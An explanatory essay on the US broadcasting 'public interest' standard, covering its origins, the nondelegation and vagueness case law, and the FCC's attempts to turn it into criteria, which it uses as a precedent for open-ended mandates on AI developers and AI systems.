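# The "public interest" standard in regulatory law as a precedent for open-ended mandates on AI

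## What an open-ended mandate is and where this one came from

The United States has licensed radio and television stations under the public interest standard since 1927. A federal agency may let a station use a frequency only if that would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase Congress has never defined. The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) applied the standard first, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the FRC in 1934, applies it today. The standard is an open-ended mandate, meaning a binding instruction that names a goal in general words and leaves whoever applies it to decide what the goal requires. Instructions to AI developers and to AI systems often have the same form, and broadcasting offers nearly a century of evidence on how such instructions work in practice.

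### The words and what they govern

The test applies when someone applies for a licence, when the licence expires, and when the holder wants to transfer it. Under section 309(a) of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the FCC must decide for each application whether a grant would serve the public interest, convenience and necessity. If it finds that a grant would, it "shall grant" the application, so its discretion lies in making that finding. Section 307(c) limits each broadcast licence term to eight years, and the holder gains no right to the frequency beyond the term.

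When a licence comes up for renewal, the FCC asks whether, over the expiring term, the station served the public interest, whether the licensee committed serious violations of the law, and whether any lesser violations add up to a pattern of abuse. A station that falls short may lose its licence, but only after notice, an opportunity for a hearing and a finding that nothing mitigates the failure. The FCC may instead renew the licence on conditions or for a shorter period. Since 1996 it may not consider whether another applicant would serve the public better. The FCC reminds companies planning a merger that section 310(d) also covers indirect changes of control, so buying the company that holds a licence requires the same public interest finding as buying the licence itself.

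The wording of the standard varies within the Communications Act and has changed over time. *The "Public Interest" Standard* (Krasnow and Goodman, 1998), a history by two communications lawyers, one of them counsel to the broadcasters' trade association, lists half a dozen variants in the Act. Some sections have "public interest" alone, others "public convenience and necessity". When that trade association, the NAB (1946), reprinted section 309(a), the phrase was "public interest, convenience, or necessity"; the current text has "and" instead of "or". Read literally, the change turns three alternatives into three conditions that must all be met, but the FCC does not appear to have read it that way. In the 1980s it asked Congress to delete "convenience" and "necessity" from the broadcasting provisions because "public interest" already covered both. Congress left the words in place.

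### How the phrase got into radio law

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 after the *Titanic* disaster, with wireless telegraphy in mind. The Secretary of Commerce issued licences on request and had no authority to turn anyone down, because Congress presumed there was room for all. Commercial broadcasting began in 1920, and within a few years that presumption no longer held. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* traces the Act's collapse through two cases. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio* (1923), an appeals court held that the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, had to license every applicant who met the statutory requirements, though he could still choose the frequency and the hours. In *United States v. Zenith Radio* (1926), a district court took away his power to choose those too. An Attorney General's opinion dated 8 July 1926 then reached the same conclusion (Kahn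 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*).

Stations could now pick their own wavelength, power and schedule. According to Mark Goodman's *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism*, the government had 89 wavelengths for broadcasting, and each could carry about six stations if power was limited and transmitters were far enough apart. That left room for 534 stations in all. There were already 536, and another 425 applications were pending at a department that had no power to refuse them.

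As a stopgap, Congress passed a resolution in December 1926 that limited new broadcast licences to ninety days and made every applicant waive any claim to a wavelength based on past use (the text is in a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 47.-Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*). Eleven weeks later, in the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), Congress set up the FRC and directed it to grant and renew licences where "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served". Licensees could use a channel for up to three years at a time but could not own it. Transfers needed the licensing authority's written consent, but the Act stated no test for giving it. By 1952, Congress had tied transfers to the public interest as well, in wording from a court's footnote reproduced by Justia.

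Legislators were more cautious about the agency that would interpret the phrase than about the phrase itself. They gave the FRC most of its powers for only one year, after which the Secretary of Commerce was to take over the routine work. They then extended those powers twice, and in December 1929 made them indefinite.

There are two accounts of where the words came from, and both go back to Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act with Representative Wallace White. In the one Krasnow and Goodman repeat, the drafters were stuck until a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, suggested the whole phrase, which Dill thought "sounded pretty good". In the one Mark Goodman reports, Hoover had already used "convenience and necessity" at his radio conferences, and Dill and White added "public interest". In both, the language came from railway and utility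 regulation, where a certificate of convenience and necessity gave a company permission to operate.

The railway law from which the phrase was borrowed also imposed duties alongside the certificate, such as carrying all comers at regulated rates. Religious, educational and labour groups wanted a similar duty for radio, which would have required stations to sell airtime to anyone. According to Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, commercial broadcasters opposed this and Congress sided with them. Radio regulation therefore relied mostly on a phrase that had been only one part of a utility regime.

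Congress also added a limit that railways had never needed. Section 29 of the 1927 Act denied the agency any power of censorship and barred it from interfering with free speech by radio, although the same section banned obscene, indecent and profane language. The Museum of Broadcast Communications, in *Communications Act of 1934*, says the later statute re-enacted parts of the earlier one and kept the public interest standard. The later statute also kept the censorship ban in section 326, which notes in the U.S. Code (1994) match to section 29 and which is still in force. Since 1927, the agency has had to judge whether a station serves the public without censoring what it broadcasts, and Congress has not told it how to do both.

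### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and standards, which leave much of their content to be settled when someone decides a case. The 1927 Act contains many rules. It limited broadcasting licences to three years, barred a company from holding a licence if foreigners could vote more than a fifth of its stock, and required a ship's transmitter to reach a hundred miles by day or night. A clerk with the facts could apply any of these. The duty to distribute licences so as to give each state "fair, efficient, and equitable radio service" is already a standard, though it at least specifies what the agency is distributing and among whom. "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" specifies neither, which puts it close to the open-ended extreme.

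The choice between a rule and a standard is largely about when to work out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does this in advance and will get some unforeseen cases wrong, as Congress did in 1912. If it writes a standard, someone else has to do that work in every case. Rules therefore tend to suit large numbers of similar cases, while standards suit cases that are few or varied. Most statutes mix the two. The renewal section combines an open-ended test of service with a fairly definite test of violations, and ends by prohibiting any comparison of rivals.

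Congress in 1927 left only the criterion open, which matters for anyone drafting such a text. The rules on who would apply it and how were quite specific. At most three of the five commissioners could belong to one party, and none could have a financial interest in radio. If the FRC did not approve an application on the written submission alone, the applicant had a right to a hearing. If the FRC refused the application, the applicant could appeal to a court, and the FRC then had to file a full written statement of the facts and grounds for its decision.

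### Why legislators leave a term open

People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on its definition. Delegates to Hoover's fourth radio conference, in 1925, endorsed the idea of a public interest in radio but then deadlocked, apparently because nobody could offer an acceptable definition. The evidence for this is thin, since Krasnow and Goodman take it from an FCC chairman's 1991 testimony. The divisions in Congress are better documented. Senator Key Pittman and Representative E. L. Davis feared that the Radio Corporation of America would monopolise the air. Dill and White trusted technology and a competent agency. Senator Coleman Blease wanted to forbid any discussion of evolution. Pittman thought the public interest standard "absurd" as a defence against monopoly, but it was something enough of his colleagues could vote for.

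That kind of agreement moves the dispute to the agency. Dill himself took the words to mean that the FRC could limit advertising, prohibit programmes it judged harmful to the public and refuse renewal to stations that disobeyed. That reading is hard to reconcile with the censorship ban in his own bill. Krasnow and Goodman conclude that the standard depends on people building a new consensus among competing values each time.

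Not knowing how radio would develop was an equally good reason for an open-ended mandate in 1927. Pittman told the Senate that in his fourteen years there, no other question had come before it about which senators could know so little. The 1912 Act had recently shown the problem with writing a narrow law for a technology that then changes. Krasnow and Goodman read the new phrase as an attempt to write a more durable law that let the agency make new rules for new conditions. But an open-ended mandate is hard on the people who have to comply with it. A station owner had to invest in a transmitter without knowing what would count as good service three years later, and the agency could change its mind in the meantime. Ervin Duggan, a former commissioner, wrote that successive leaderships of the FCC had "oscillated wildly" between enthusiasm for the standard and distaste for it.

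Another reason to give an agency an open-ended mandate is expertise. Congress modelled the FRC on the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, with a professional staff under commissioners who had no stake in the industry. Relying on experts makes good sense for questions engineers can answer, such as how far apart two transmitters must stand, but less sense for deciding whether a town is better off with sermons or dance music. Section 4 of the Act applied the same phrase to both kinds of decision, telling the FRC to assign frequencies and to "prescribe the nature of the service" that each class of station would give. The risk is that specialists who earn authority on technical questions also gain it over programming, where they are unelected, have no special claim to be right, and the public has little to hold them to. Glen Robinson, whom Krasnow and Goodman quote,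 called the standard "vague to the point of vacuousness". That charge also matters constitutionally, because US courts require Congress to give an agency some principle to follow.

A legislature that left a term open because it knew too little could write rules later, once cases had accumulated and it had learned more. If it left the term open because its members disagreed about values, more cases may not reduce the disagreement. If it was relying on expertise, who interprets the term matters at least as much as how the term is worded.

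### The public trustee model

The 1927 Act set out when the agency should grant a licence but was much less clear about what the licensee owed in return. The traditional answer is the public trustee model, in which a broadcaster holds its frequency on behalf of the public and must serve the public in return. Hoover had put the idea to the 1925 conference, calling the ether "a public medium" whose use "must be for public benefit". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927* counts public ownership of the spectrum among the assumptions behind the statute.

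The best-known statement of the model comes from *Schaeffer Radio Co.*, an unpublished FRC decision of 1930. The FRC accepted that a manager's conscience and judgment are personal, but held that he must run the station "as if owned by the public", as though the people of a town had built it and handed it to the best man available with instructions to manage it in their interest. Brotman attributes this passage to the 1927 Act, but the Act contains nothing like it. So it was an agency interpreting its mandate, rather than Congress, that put the trust into those words.

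The model starts from the premise that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government must exclude most people from broadcasting. It justifies this exclusion on the grounds that those who get a licence will use it for the benefit of those who do not. White likewise told his colleagues in Congress that the public's right to service ranked above any individual's right to transmit. Brotman observes, however, that the government's licensing system creates part of the scarcity. Doubts about the scarcity make licensees' duty to serve the public harder to defend, and critics have used them to argue for a marketplace model, in which audience choice among competing stations defines the public interest.

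The trustee comparison is also imperfect, because a private trustee has named beneficiaries and a deed, while a broadcaster's beneficiaries are the whole public, who have given it no instructions. The station manager has to decide every day what the public's interest is, and years later the agency decides whether he was right, so broadcasting has always had two interpreters of the same words.

### Three ways to carry the precedent over to AI

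Because those roles are separable, "the public interest standard for AI" can mean several things. An AI developer might have the station's role, or both the station's and the agency's. Or an AI system might interpret the standard itself. Arguments that confuse these cases go wrong because a safeguard that worked on a licensee may not work on an interpreter.

| Arrangement | Who writes the mandate | Who must serve it | Who interprets it with authority | Who can correct the interpreter |
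|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Congress | The station | The FCC | Courts and Congress |
| Developer as licensee | A legislature | The developer | An agency | Courts and the legislature |
| Developer under its own charter | The company's founders or owners | The company | Its directors | Whoever the charter and company law empower |
| AI system as interpreter | The developer | The AI system | The AI system, case by case | The developer |

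The AI mandate closest to the broadcasting standard would treat the developer as a licensee. A statute would tell an agency to let a company train or release a model only where that served the public interest. In broadcasting, the agency could withhold a frequency, which the government controlled and licensed for only a few years at a time, and the shortage of frequencies justified broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest. A drafter would have to work out what an AI agency could grant and take back, and what could replace scarcity as the justification for the duty.

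An AI developer can also bind itself, for instance by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must balance against profit. Such a charter can be as open-ended as the 1927 public interest standard, but it involves no licence, expiry date or commission. The directors run the company and also judge whether they have run it well. It still needs to be settled who outside the board could challenge their reading of the charter, and by what means.

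In the remaining arrangement, the AI system takes the agency's role. Developers train AI systems on principles written in natural language, often called a constitution, and use the same principles to judge the systems' answers. The system has to decide what a general principle requires for a particular request, much as the FRC had to decide what "public interest" required of a particular applicant in Chicago. The FRC, however, did so after notice and a hearing, and had to explain a refusal to a court. Only this arrangement raises the questions of how an AI system arrives at its reading and whether anything could do for it what hearings, reasons and appeals did for the agency.

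## Checking that a legislature may delegate so much

Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving that power away. If the public interest standard were as vacuous as Glen Robinson claimed, Congress would in effect have left the FCC to write broadcasting law itself. Congress may, however, give an agency discretion in carrying out a law. Courts use the intelligible principle test to decide whether a delegation is lawful, and the broadcasting standard passed it in 1943.

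### How the test works

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives the fullest recent statement of the test. A court looks in the statute for the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. It reads both in the context of the whole statute, so a vague phrase can get its meaning from the statute's purposes, definitions or surrounding provisions. The court may also ask whether judges and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give. It needs to give very little when it lets an agency define a "country elevator" for storing grain, but much more when the agency's decisions will affect the whole economy.

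The test comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), which concerned a law that let the President adjust customs duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice Taft held that Congress may delegate if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow. He refused to apply a stricter test to taxes.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products without declaring a policy or setting any criterion for whether, when or how he should do so. In *Schechter Poultry*, Congress had let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country. It had stated some general aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy, but the Court found these insufficient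 for such a large power with almost no limits on what a code could contain. The broadcasting case matters because "public interest" looks rather like those general aims.

### NBC v. United States

In 1938 the FCC began investigating chain broadcasting, in which many stations carry the same network programme at once. A committee of commissioners heard 96 witnesses over 73 days. Of the country's 660 commercial stations, 341 were affiliated with a national network, and NBC and CBS controlled more than 85 per cent of night-time broadcasting power. The FCC concluded that their contracts with affiliates stopped stations from choosing the programmes that best suited their listeners. In 1939, for example, Mutual, a smaller network, had exclusive rights to broadcast baseball's World Series and offered it to stations across the country. NBC and CBS used the exclusivity clauses in their contracts to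 stop affiliates from carrying the games, including in places that had no other station, and thousands of people could not hear them.

The FCC adopted its Chain Broadcasting Regulations in May 1941, with two of its seven members dissenting. It framed them as conditions on station licences, although their main target was the networks. It would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract:

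- barred the station from carrying other networks' programmes;
- stopped the network from offering a programme the station had turned down to another station in the area;
- tied the station to the network for more than two years (the usual contract ran for five);
- let the network claim airtime at less than 56 days' notice, or for more than three hours in any of four parts of the broadcast day;
- kept the station from rejecting programmes it considered unsuitable or contrary to the public interest;
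- penalised the station for setting its own rates for non-network airtime.

Another rule restricted the networks' ownership of stations where this would reduce competition. The FCC also adopted a rule against one company running two networks at once, but suspended it before the Supreme Court ruled.

NBC and CBS sued, arguing that the FCC's powers covered only engineering and that, if "public interest" extended to business contracts, the phrase was too vague to be constitutional. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), rejected both arguments.

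Frankfurter said the networks were treating the FCC as "a kind of traffic officer" who only kept stations from interfering with each other. But the Act also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Because frequencies were scarce, somebody had to choose among applicants, and engineering could not decide between two with equally good equipment and finances. Frankfurter imagined a town with room for only two stations. If one man obtained both licences and broadcast the same programmes on both, the signals would not suffer, but the town would lose half its possible service.

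Frankfurter answered the delegation objection much more briefly, relying on a 1932 railway case. The Court had said there that it was a mistake to treat "public interest" as a mere general reference to public welfare, because the statute's purpose, its requirements and the context of the provision gave the phrase a standard. In broadcasting, Frankfurter took that standard to be the listening public's interest in "the larger and more effective use of radio", quoting section 303(g) of the Communications Act. The Act also told the FCC to distribute service fairly among states and communities. He read it as giving the FCC no authority to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

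Frankfurter read the same Act broadly when deciding what the FCC could do and narrowly when deciding whether Congress had delegated too much. He found that the FCC's powers were "not niggardly but expansive," because Congress could not have listed in advance every problem of such a fast-changing industry. On the delegation question, he found that the phrase "public interest" was limited by its context. The two readings are compatible only because the context limits the FCC to radio service while leaving open most of what makes radio service good.

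Justice Frank Murphy did not think the phrase unconstitutionally vague either, but he dissented because the surrounding text did not mention network contracts. He thought control over the business of a national industry was important enough to "warrant explicit mention", and that Congress was unlikely to have left it to be inferred from a licensing test.

### Whitman and Gundy

The most relevant later cases also depended on how the justices read the statute's words. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", reading "requisite" to mean neither higher nor lower than necessary. The statute in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) appeared to let the Attorney General decide whether and how people convicted of sex offences before it was passed had to register. Four justices voted to uphold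 it after reading it to require him to register those people as soon as feasible.

*Gundy* nevertheless suggested that the test might soon become stricter. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) counts four justices who signalled support for reviving the doctrine. Six years later, one of them, Chief Justice Roberts, joined the majority that declined to revive it.

### Consumers' Research and the meaning of "sufficient"

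That case was about the FCC's Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for people and institutions the market would otherwise serve poorly. Each quarter, the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by telecommunications carriers' projected revenue, and each carrier pays that share of its own revenue. The share was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, because the statute set neither a rate nor a cap.

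On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, refused to require that the statute set a numerical limit on what the FCC could collect. She pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy such a rule, while a tightly worded law without a figure would fail it. The statute told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for universal service, and she read that word as setting both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC had to raise enough to fund universal service but no more than that.

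A ceiling of that kind does not constrain an agency that can make the programme as large as it likes. So Kagan had to ask what the money had to be sufficient for. She found that the statute named the beneficiaries: people in rural and other high-cost areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It also required the services to be affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. The FCC could update the list of services as technology changed, but only by applying the same criteria.

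The statute also uses the old broadcasting phrase, letting the FCC add principles of its own if they are necessary for "the public interest, convenience, and necessity" and consistent with the Act. The challengers saw this as letting the agency rewrite its own powers. Kagan replied that added principles could not override the ones Congress had written, and that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from that statute's purposes. She cited *NBC*, which used the same reasoning in 1943.

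Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He regarded the contributions as a tax, and said the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress. Even if a cap on the total were enough, this statute had none. The fund's spending had grown from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. The share of revenue that carriers had to contribute had risen from under 4 per cent to almost 37 per cent, partly because the revenue subject to the charge had shrunk. Kagan answered that some programmes had barely started in 1998, and that the amount charged had stayed roughly constant in real terms since 1999.

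Gorsuch's stronger point was about the criteria, which the statute requires the FCC only to "consider." Since 1997 the FCC itself had said that a service did not have to meet every one. He accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. According to the Harvard Law Review comment, he distinguished "universal service" from terms such as "public interest" because "universal service" had no similarly long-standing and well-understood meaning in this context. His dissent was therefore not an attack on the broadcasting standard.

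Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but argued that when Congress delegates power to an agency whose heads the President cannot freely remove, no elected official answers for the result. He suggested either making those officials removable at will or applying a stricter nondelegation test to their agencies. He did not think the FCC was such an agency, because no statute protects its commissioners from removal. A year later, the Court took the first option in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The ruling weakens Kavanaugh's case for a stricter test but gives the President more control over the people who interpret open-ended mandates.

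### Letting a private body do the work

A private, non-profit company owned by an association of carriers, rather than the FCC, projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue estimates. A separate limit therefore applies, the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving "unsupervised governmental authority" to a private actor (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026).

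Two coal cases show the limit on delegating power to private parties. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940), it approved a replacement under which boards of producers proposed prices and an agency accepted, rejected or changed them. The Court later treated the fund's administrator, a private company, like the boards in *Sunshine Anthracite*. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, hears complaints against it afresh and sets the final contribution. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear.

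Consumers' Research objected that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the private company's recommendations. Kagan held that the rate of approval did not matter as long as the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's consent. The FCC might rarely reject them because the two sides had already settled their differences informally, or because the company's task left little to argue about. This test is reasonable for adding up revenue figures, but it would be a weak safeguard where a private body made difficult judgements and the agency lacked the staff to check them, because formal consent would still be enough.

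The majority also rejected the lower court's view that two delegations, each lawful alone, could be unlawful in combination. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine has any basis in the Constitution's text, but no other justice joined her opinion.

### Whether the test limits anything

The Harvard Law Review comment calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax", and the record supports that criticism. The Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, most recently in 1935. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* answers that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a statute in future. That is true, but few legislators are likely to worry about a power the Court has not used in nine decades.

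A better defence of the test is that it changes how judges read statutes. In *Consumers' Research* the majority upheld the law by treating its criteria as mandatory, which took away some of the discretion the FCC had claimed since 1997. The agency could no longer rely on those criteria to fund a service as essential to education if most households did not already subscribe to it. Gorsuch warned that this reading put existing broadband subsidies in doubt. If the FCC has to cut a programme as a result, the test will have limited its power even though the Court struck nothing down. The majority declined, however, to decide whether the sections on "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers give enough guidance, because the challengers had made no separate argument about them.

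Context narrows the standard less in broadcasting. The Communications Act requires the FCC to promote the effective use of radio, distribute service fairly and consider matters such as an applicant's character, finances and technical ability. These provisions exclude some reasons for a decision, but they would not settle a choice between broadcasting sermons and dance music. "Public interest" therefore has some limits, contrary to what the critics claim, but they are right that it leaves most of the hard choices to the agency. This test is a low bar for someone drafting an open-ended mandate. Passing it shows that a court can find a purpose in the statute, but is little evidence that the people applying the statute will know what to do.

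### Major questions

Even when a broad delegation passes the intelligible principle test, the major questions doctrine can limit how an agency uses it. Under this doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not given an agency power over a matter of great economic and political significance unless it clearly said so. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Court held that the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to push electricity generation towards renewable energy. The statute stays in force, and the agency loses only the disputed power. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh said that this doctrine and the end of judicial deference to agencies' readings of their own statutes had eased many of the worries about broad delegation.

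Murphy used much the same reasoning in his 1943 dissent in *NBC*. A court following it today might ask whether a test for granting licences clearly authorised the FCC to reorganise the network business. The FCC could reasonably answer that section 303(i) expressly lets it make special regulations for stations engaged in chain broadcasting. An agency relying on "public interest" alone would have a weaker case.

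The standing of the major questions doctrine became less certain in 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 emergency powers law that lets the President "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, six Supreme Court justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. The law does not mention tariffs, and the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in that. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The law professor Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". But the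 case did not abolish it, and a drafter who wants an agency to have a far-reaching power should still name that power.

The intelligible principle test did not change during the term. The Court decided *Learning Resources* on what the statute authorised, so it did not need to decide whether Congress could have delegated so much. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* (2026) reports that on 22 June the justices declined to hear a case that could have revived the nondelegation doctrine. A company had argued that Congress gave the EPA too much authority over a programme to phase down refrigerants. The Court did not explain its order, according to Clark's *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (2026), and a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

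### Fair notice to the regulated party

Vagueness doctrine protects regulated parties. It concerns what they could have known, whereas the nondelegation cases concern what Congress told the agency. Due process requires the law to give people fair notice of what it forbids or requires, and to be precise enough that officials do not enforce it arbitrarily.

In 2004 the FCC announced that even a single, fleeting expletive could count as indecent, after years of treating isolated ones more leniently. It then found that Fox and ABC had broken the indecency rules with brief swearing and brief nudity in programmes aired before the announcement. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set those findings aside because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. The Court did not rule on whether the new policy was constitutional, and the FCC remained free to change it.

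The two defects also have different remedies. An agency can reduce vagueness by publishing its interpretation before it penalises anyone. It cannot repair an unlawful delegation this way, because the Court held in *Whitman* that an agency's decision to limit its own discretion does not supply the principle Congress left out. The FCC gave notice through the Chain Broadcasting Regulations, which listed the contract terms that would disqualify a station from a licence, and it postponed their effective date several times so that stations and networks could adjust.

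## Turning "public interest" into usable criteria

Officials reviewing licence renewals cannot apply "public interest, convenience, or necessity" directly. They need to know what to look for in a station's programmes and how much of it is enough. Within two years, the FRC suggested what to look for, but staff had no general figures for how much was enough until the FCC gave them some in 1973. *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow* (Chamberlin, 1982) uses FCC files and interviews with former commissioners and staff to trace one part of this effort, the encouragement of programmes about public issues.

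### The 1928 statement

By 1928 the FRC's critics were demanding a definition. Senator Dill was also unhappy without one, though he had helped put the undefined phrase into the Act a year earlier. On 23 August the FRC refused to provide one, in a statement that Kahn reprints. It said that a definition covering every eventuality was "manifestly impossible" and that the phrase was no vaguer than "unfair methods of competition", which was already in federal law. The phrase also had to apply to ships, aircraft and amateurs. The FRC expected the Supreme Court to define it gradually, as cases came up.

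The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) did offer some principles for broadcasting. Stations had to keep to their frequencies, and the FRC thought listeners were better off with fewer stations than with interference. It objected to city stations that mostly played ordinary phonograph records, because people could buy the records in shops and the stations took up frequencies that others might have used for original programmes. Advertising had to be incidental to the programme. The FRC thought reading out prices usually offended listeners, though it conceded that Iowa might be an exception. It considered on-air quarrels between rival station owners a waste of a public channel. It could also consider an applicant's character, finances and past record.

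None of this set a minimum level of service. Because there were more applicants than channels, the FRC used a test it called "comparative", under which the stations that gave the least service "must be sacrificed for those who give the most". Such a test can identify which stations to drop when the band is full, but not how much service a station with no rival owes. The statement of principles was not binding by itself, but the FRC was refusing licences at the same time. In 1928 it denied 62 stations the authority to broadcast, for reasons that included personal attacks, heavy use of records and a lack of community service.

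### Great Lakes and the well-rounded programme

The *Great Lakes* decision (1929) arose when three Chicago-area stations, all with good reputations, wanted time on the same clear channel, a frequency reserved for one station or very few nationwide. The FRC first asked what kind of public utility a station resembled. A telephone company has to carry anyone's message. An electricity company owes its duty to the people who use the electricity, and the government does not mind where the company buys its coal as long as the light is good. The FRC decided that a station was more like the electricity company, which made service to listeners the test.

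The FRC derived its longest-lasting criterion from this. A station had to serve, in fair measure, the "tastes, needs, and desires" of every sizeable group of listeners. Its programme should be "well-rounded", with classical and lighter music, religion, education, public events, discussion, weather, market reports, news and something for every member of the family. The FRC declined to fix hours for any of these. According to Krasnow and Goodman's summary, if two stations wanted the same frequency, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the advantage unless their programmes differed substantially. In that case, the station with the better programmes had the advantage.

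The FRC used the same reasoning against stations that existed to promote a creed or cause, which it called "propaganda stations". It argued that there was no room for every school of thought to have its own station, so licensing some would be unfair to the rest. Existing religious stations could stay on the air, but generally with worse frequencies or fewer hours. In applying a criterion about balance, the FRC had come to rank speakers by their purpose, two years after Congress barred it from censorship.

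The decision settled only the applications before the FRC, and an appeals court partly overruled it in 1930. However, Chamberlin notes that the court didn't challenge any of the decision's ideas about service. Kahn finds that the demand for balanced programming also underlies the FCC's later statements, including its 1960 statement.

### The Blue Book

The FRC had usually checked a station's programmes when its licence came up for renewal, but the FCC stopped doing so. Its legal, accounting and engineering departments approved the applications, the commissioners renewed them in batches, and nobody compared what a station had broadcast with what it had promised. In the early 1940s Commissioner Clifford Durr began abstaining from these votes because he could not tell whether the stations were serving the public. He and his staff went through the records themselves. Their findings troubled the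 other commissioners enough that in April 1945 the FCC gave more than twenty stations only temporary renewals.

In March 1946 the FCC published its conclusions as *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees*, soon known as the Blue Book after its cover. The FCC told stations to give "adequate" time to discussion of public issues, to carry a "reasonable" number of local live programmes and of programmes without advertising, and to limit advertising elsewhere. It set no hours or percentages. At renewal it would compare the time a station had promised for each category with the time it had delivered, so each station would in effect set its own target.

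The Blue Book was a policy statement, with no fixed penalty for ignoring it. The FCC could enforce it only through licensing, and soon gave up trying. The industry magazine *Broadcasting* and NAB president Justin Miller campaigned against it for three months, and Congress was also hostile. But a reporting method survived. From 1947 until 1981, the FCC had stations report their programmes for a "composite week" of seven days, each of which it picked from a different month.

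For years the FCC collected these figures and did very little with them. Chamberlin found no serious examination of renewal forms in the rest of the 1940s or the 1950s. In 1955 the FCC renewed the licence of WTIX in New Orleans, although Commissioner John Doerfer contended that the station had broadcast no religious, educational or discussion programmes. Doerfer said such renewals nullified the standards. A year later he coined the phrase "lifted eyebrow" for the FCC's habit of encouraging certain programmes without enforcing its policies.

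### Asking the stations to define it

Scandals over rigged quiz shows and secret payments to disc jockeys put the FCC under pressure to act again, and in 1960 it issued a new programming statement. The statement left stations to define most of what the public interest required. A licensee's main duty was now to make a "diligent, positive and continuing effort" to discover and fulfil the tastes, needs and desires of its area. The FCC listed fourteen elements that were usually necessary: local self-expression, local talent, children's programmes, religion, education, public affairs, editorials by the station, political broadcasts, agriculture, news, weather and market reports, sport, service to minority groups, and entertainment.

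Almost any programme seems to fit something on this list, which the FCC added was not a "rigid mold" or a "fixed formula". Broadcasters found this acceptable, and the statement remained the basic policy for at least twenty years. Its practical effect depended on the application forms, and a divided FCC took more than four years to adopt new ones. The new forms defined public affairs programmes as talks, documentaries and similar programmes that primarily concerned local, national and international affairs. The FCC did not replace this circular definition until 1976.

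Many stations took "needs" to mean tastes. Some reported that their town needed more country and western music, or more sport, but apparently had no need for better schools or roads. After the communications lawyers' association asked for clarification, the FCC published a primer in 1971 that set out how an applicant should survey its community:

1. Establish the community's racial, ethnic, economic and social make-up.
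2. Consult representatives of its main groups and survey the general public.
3. List every problem they raise.
4. Choose which problems to address, and propose programmes about them.

The FCC now explained that "needs" meant community problems. A station could choose in good faith which problems to cover, taking into account its format, its audience and what other local stations offered. The primer indicated that these problems should take up a "significant" part of a station's programming, and that a station covering only one or two would have to explain why. The revised primer of 1976 left out both points.

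Applicants had to carry out the survey, so it was more binding than the list of programme types, but it only required them to follow a procedure. Henry Baumann, deputy chief of the FCC's Broadcast Bureau, told Chamberlin that nobody in Washington could judge whether a station served its community. Unless someone in the community objected, he said, the FCC could do little at renewal beyond checking that the paperwork was complete. Stations that reported their costs to the FCC spent an average of $3,411 a year on surveys.

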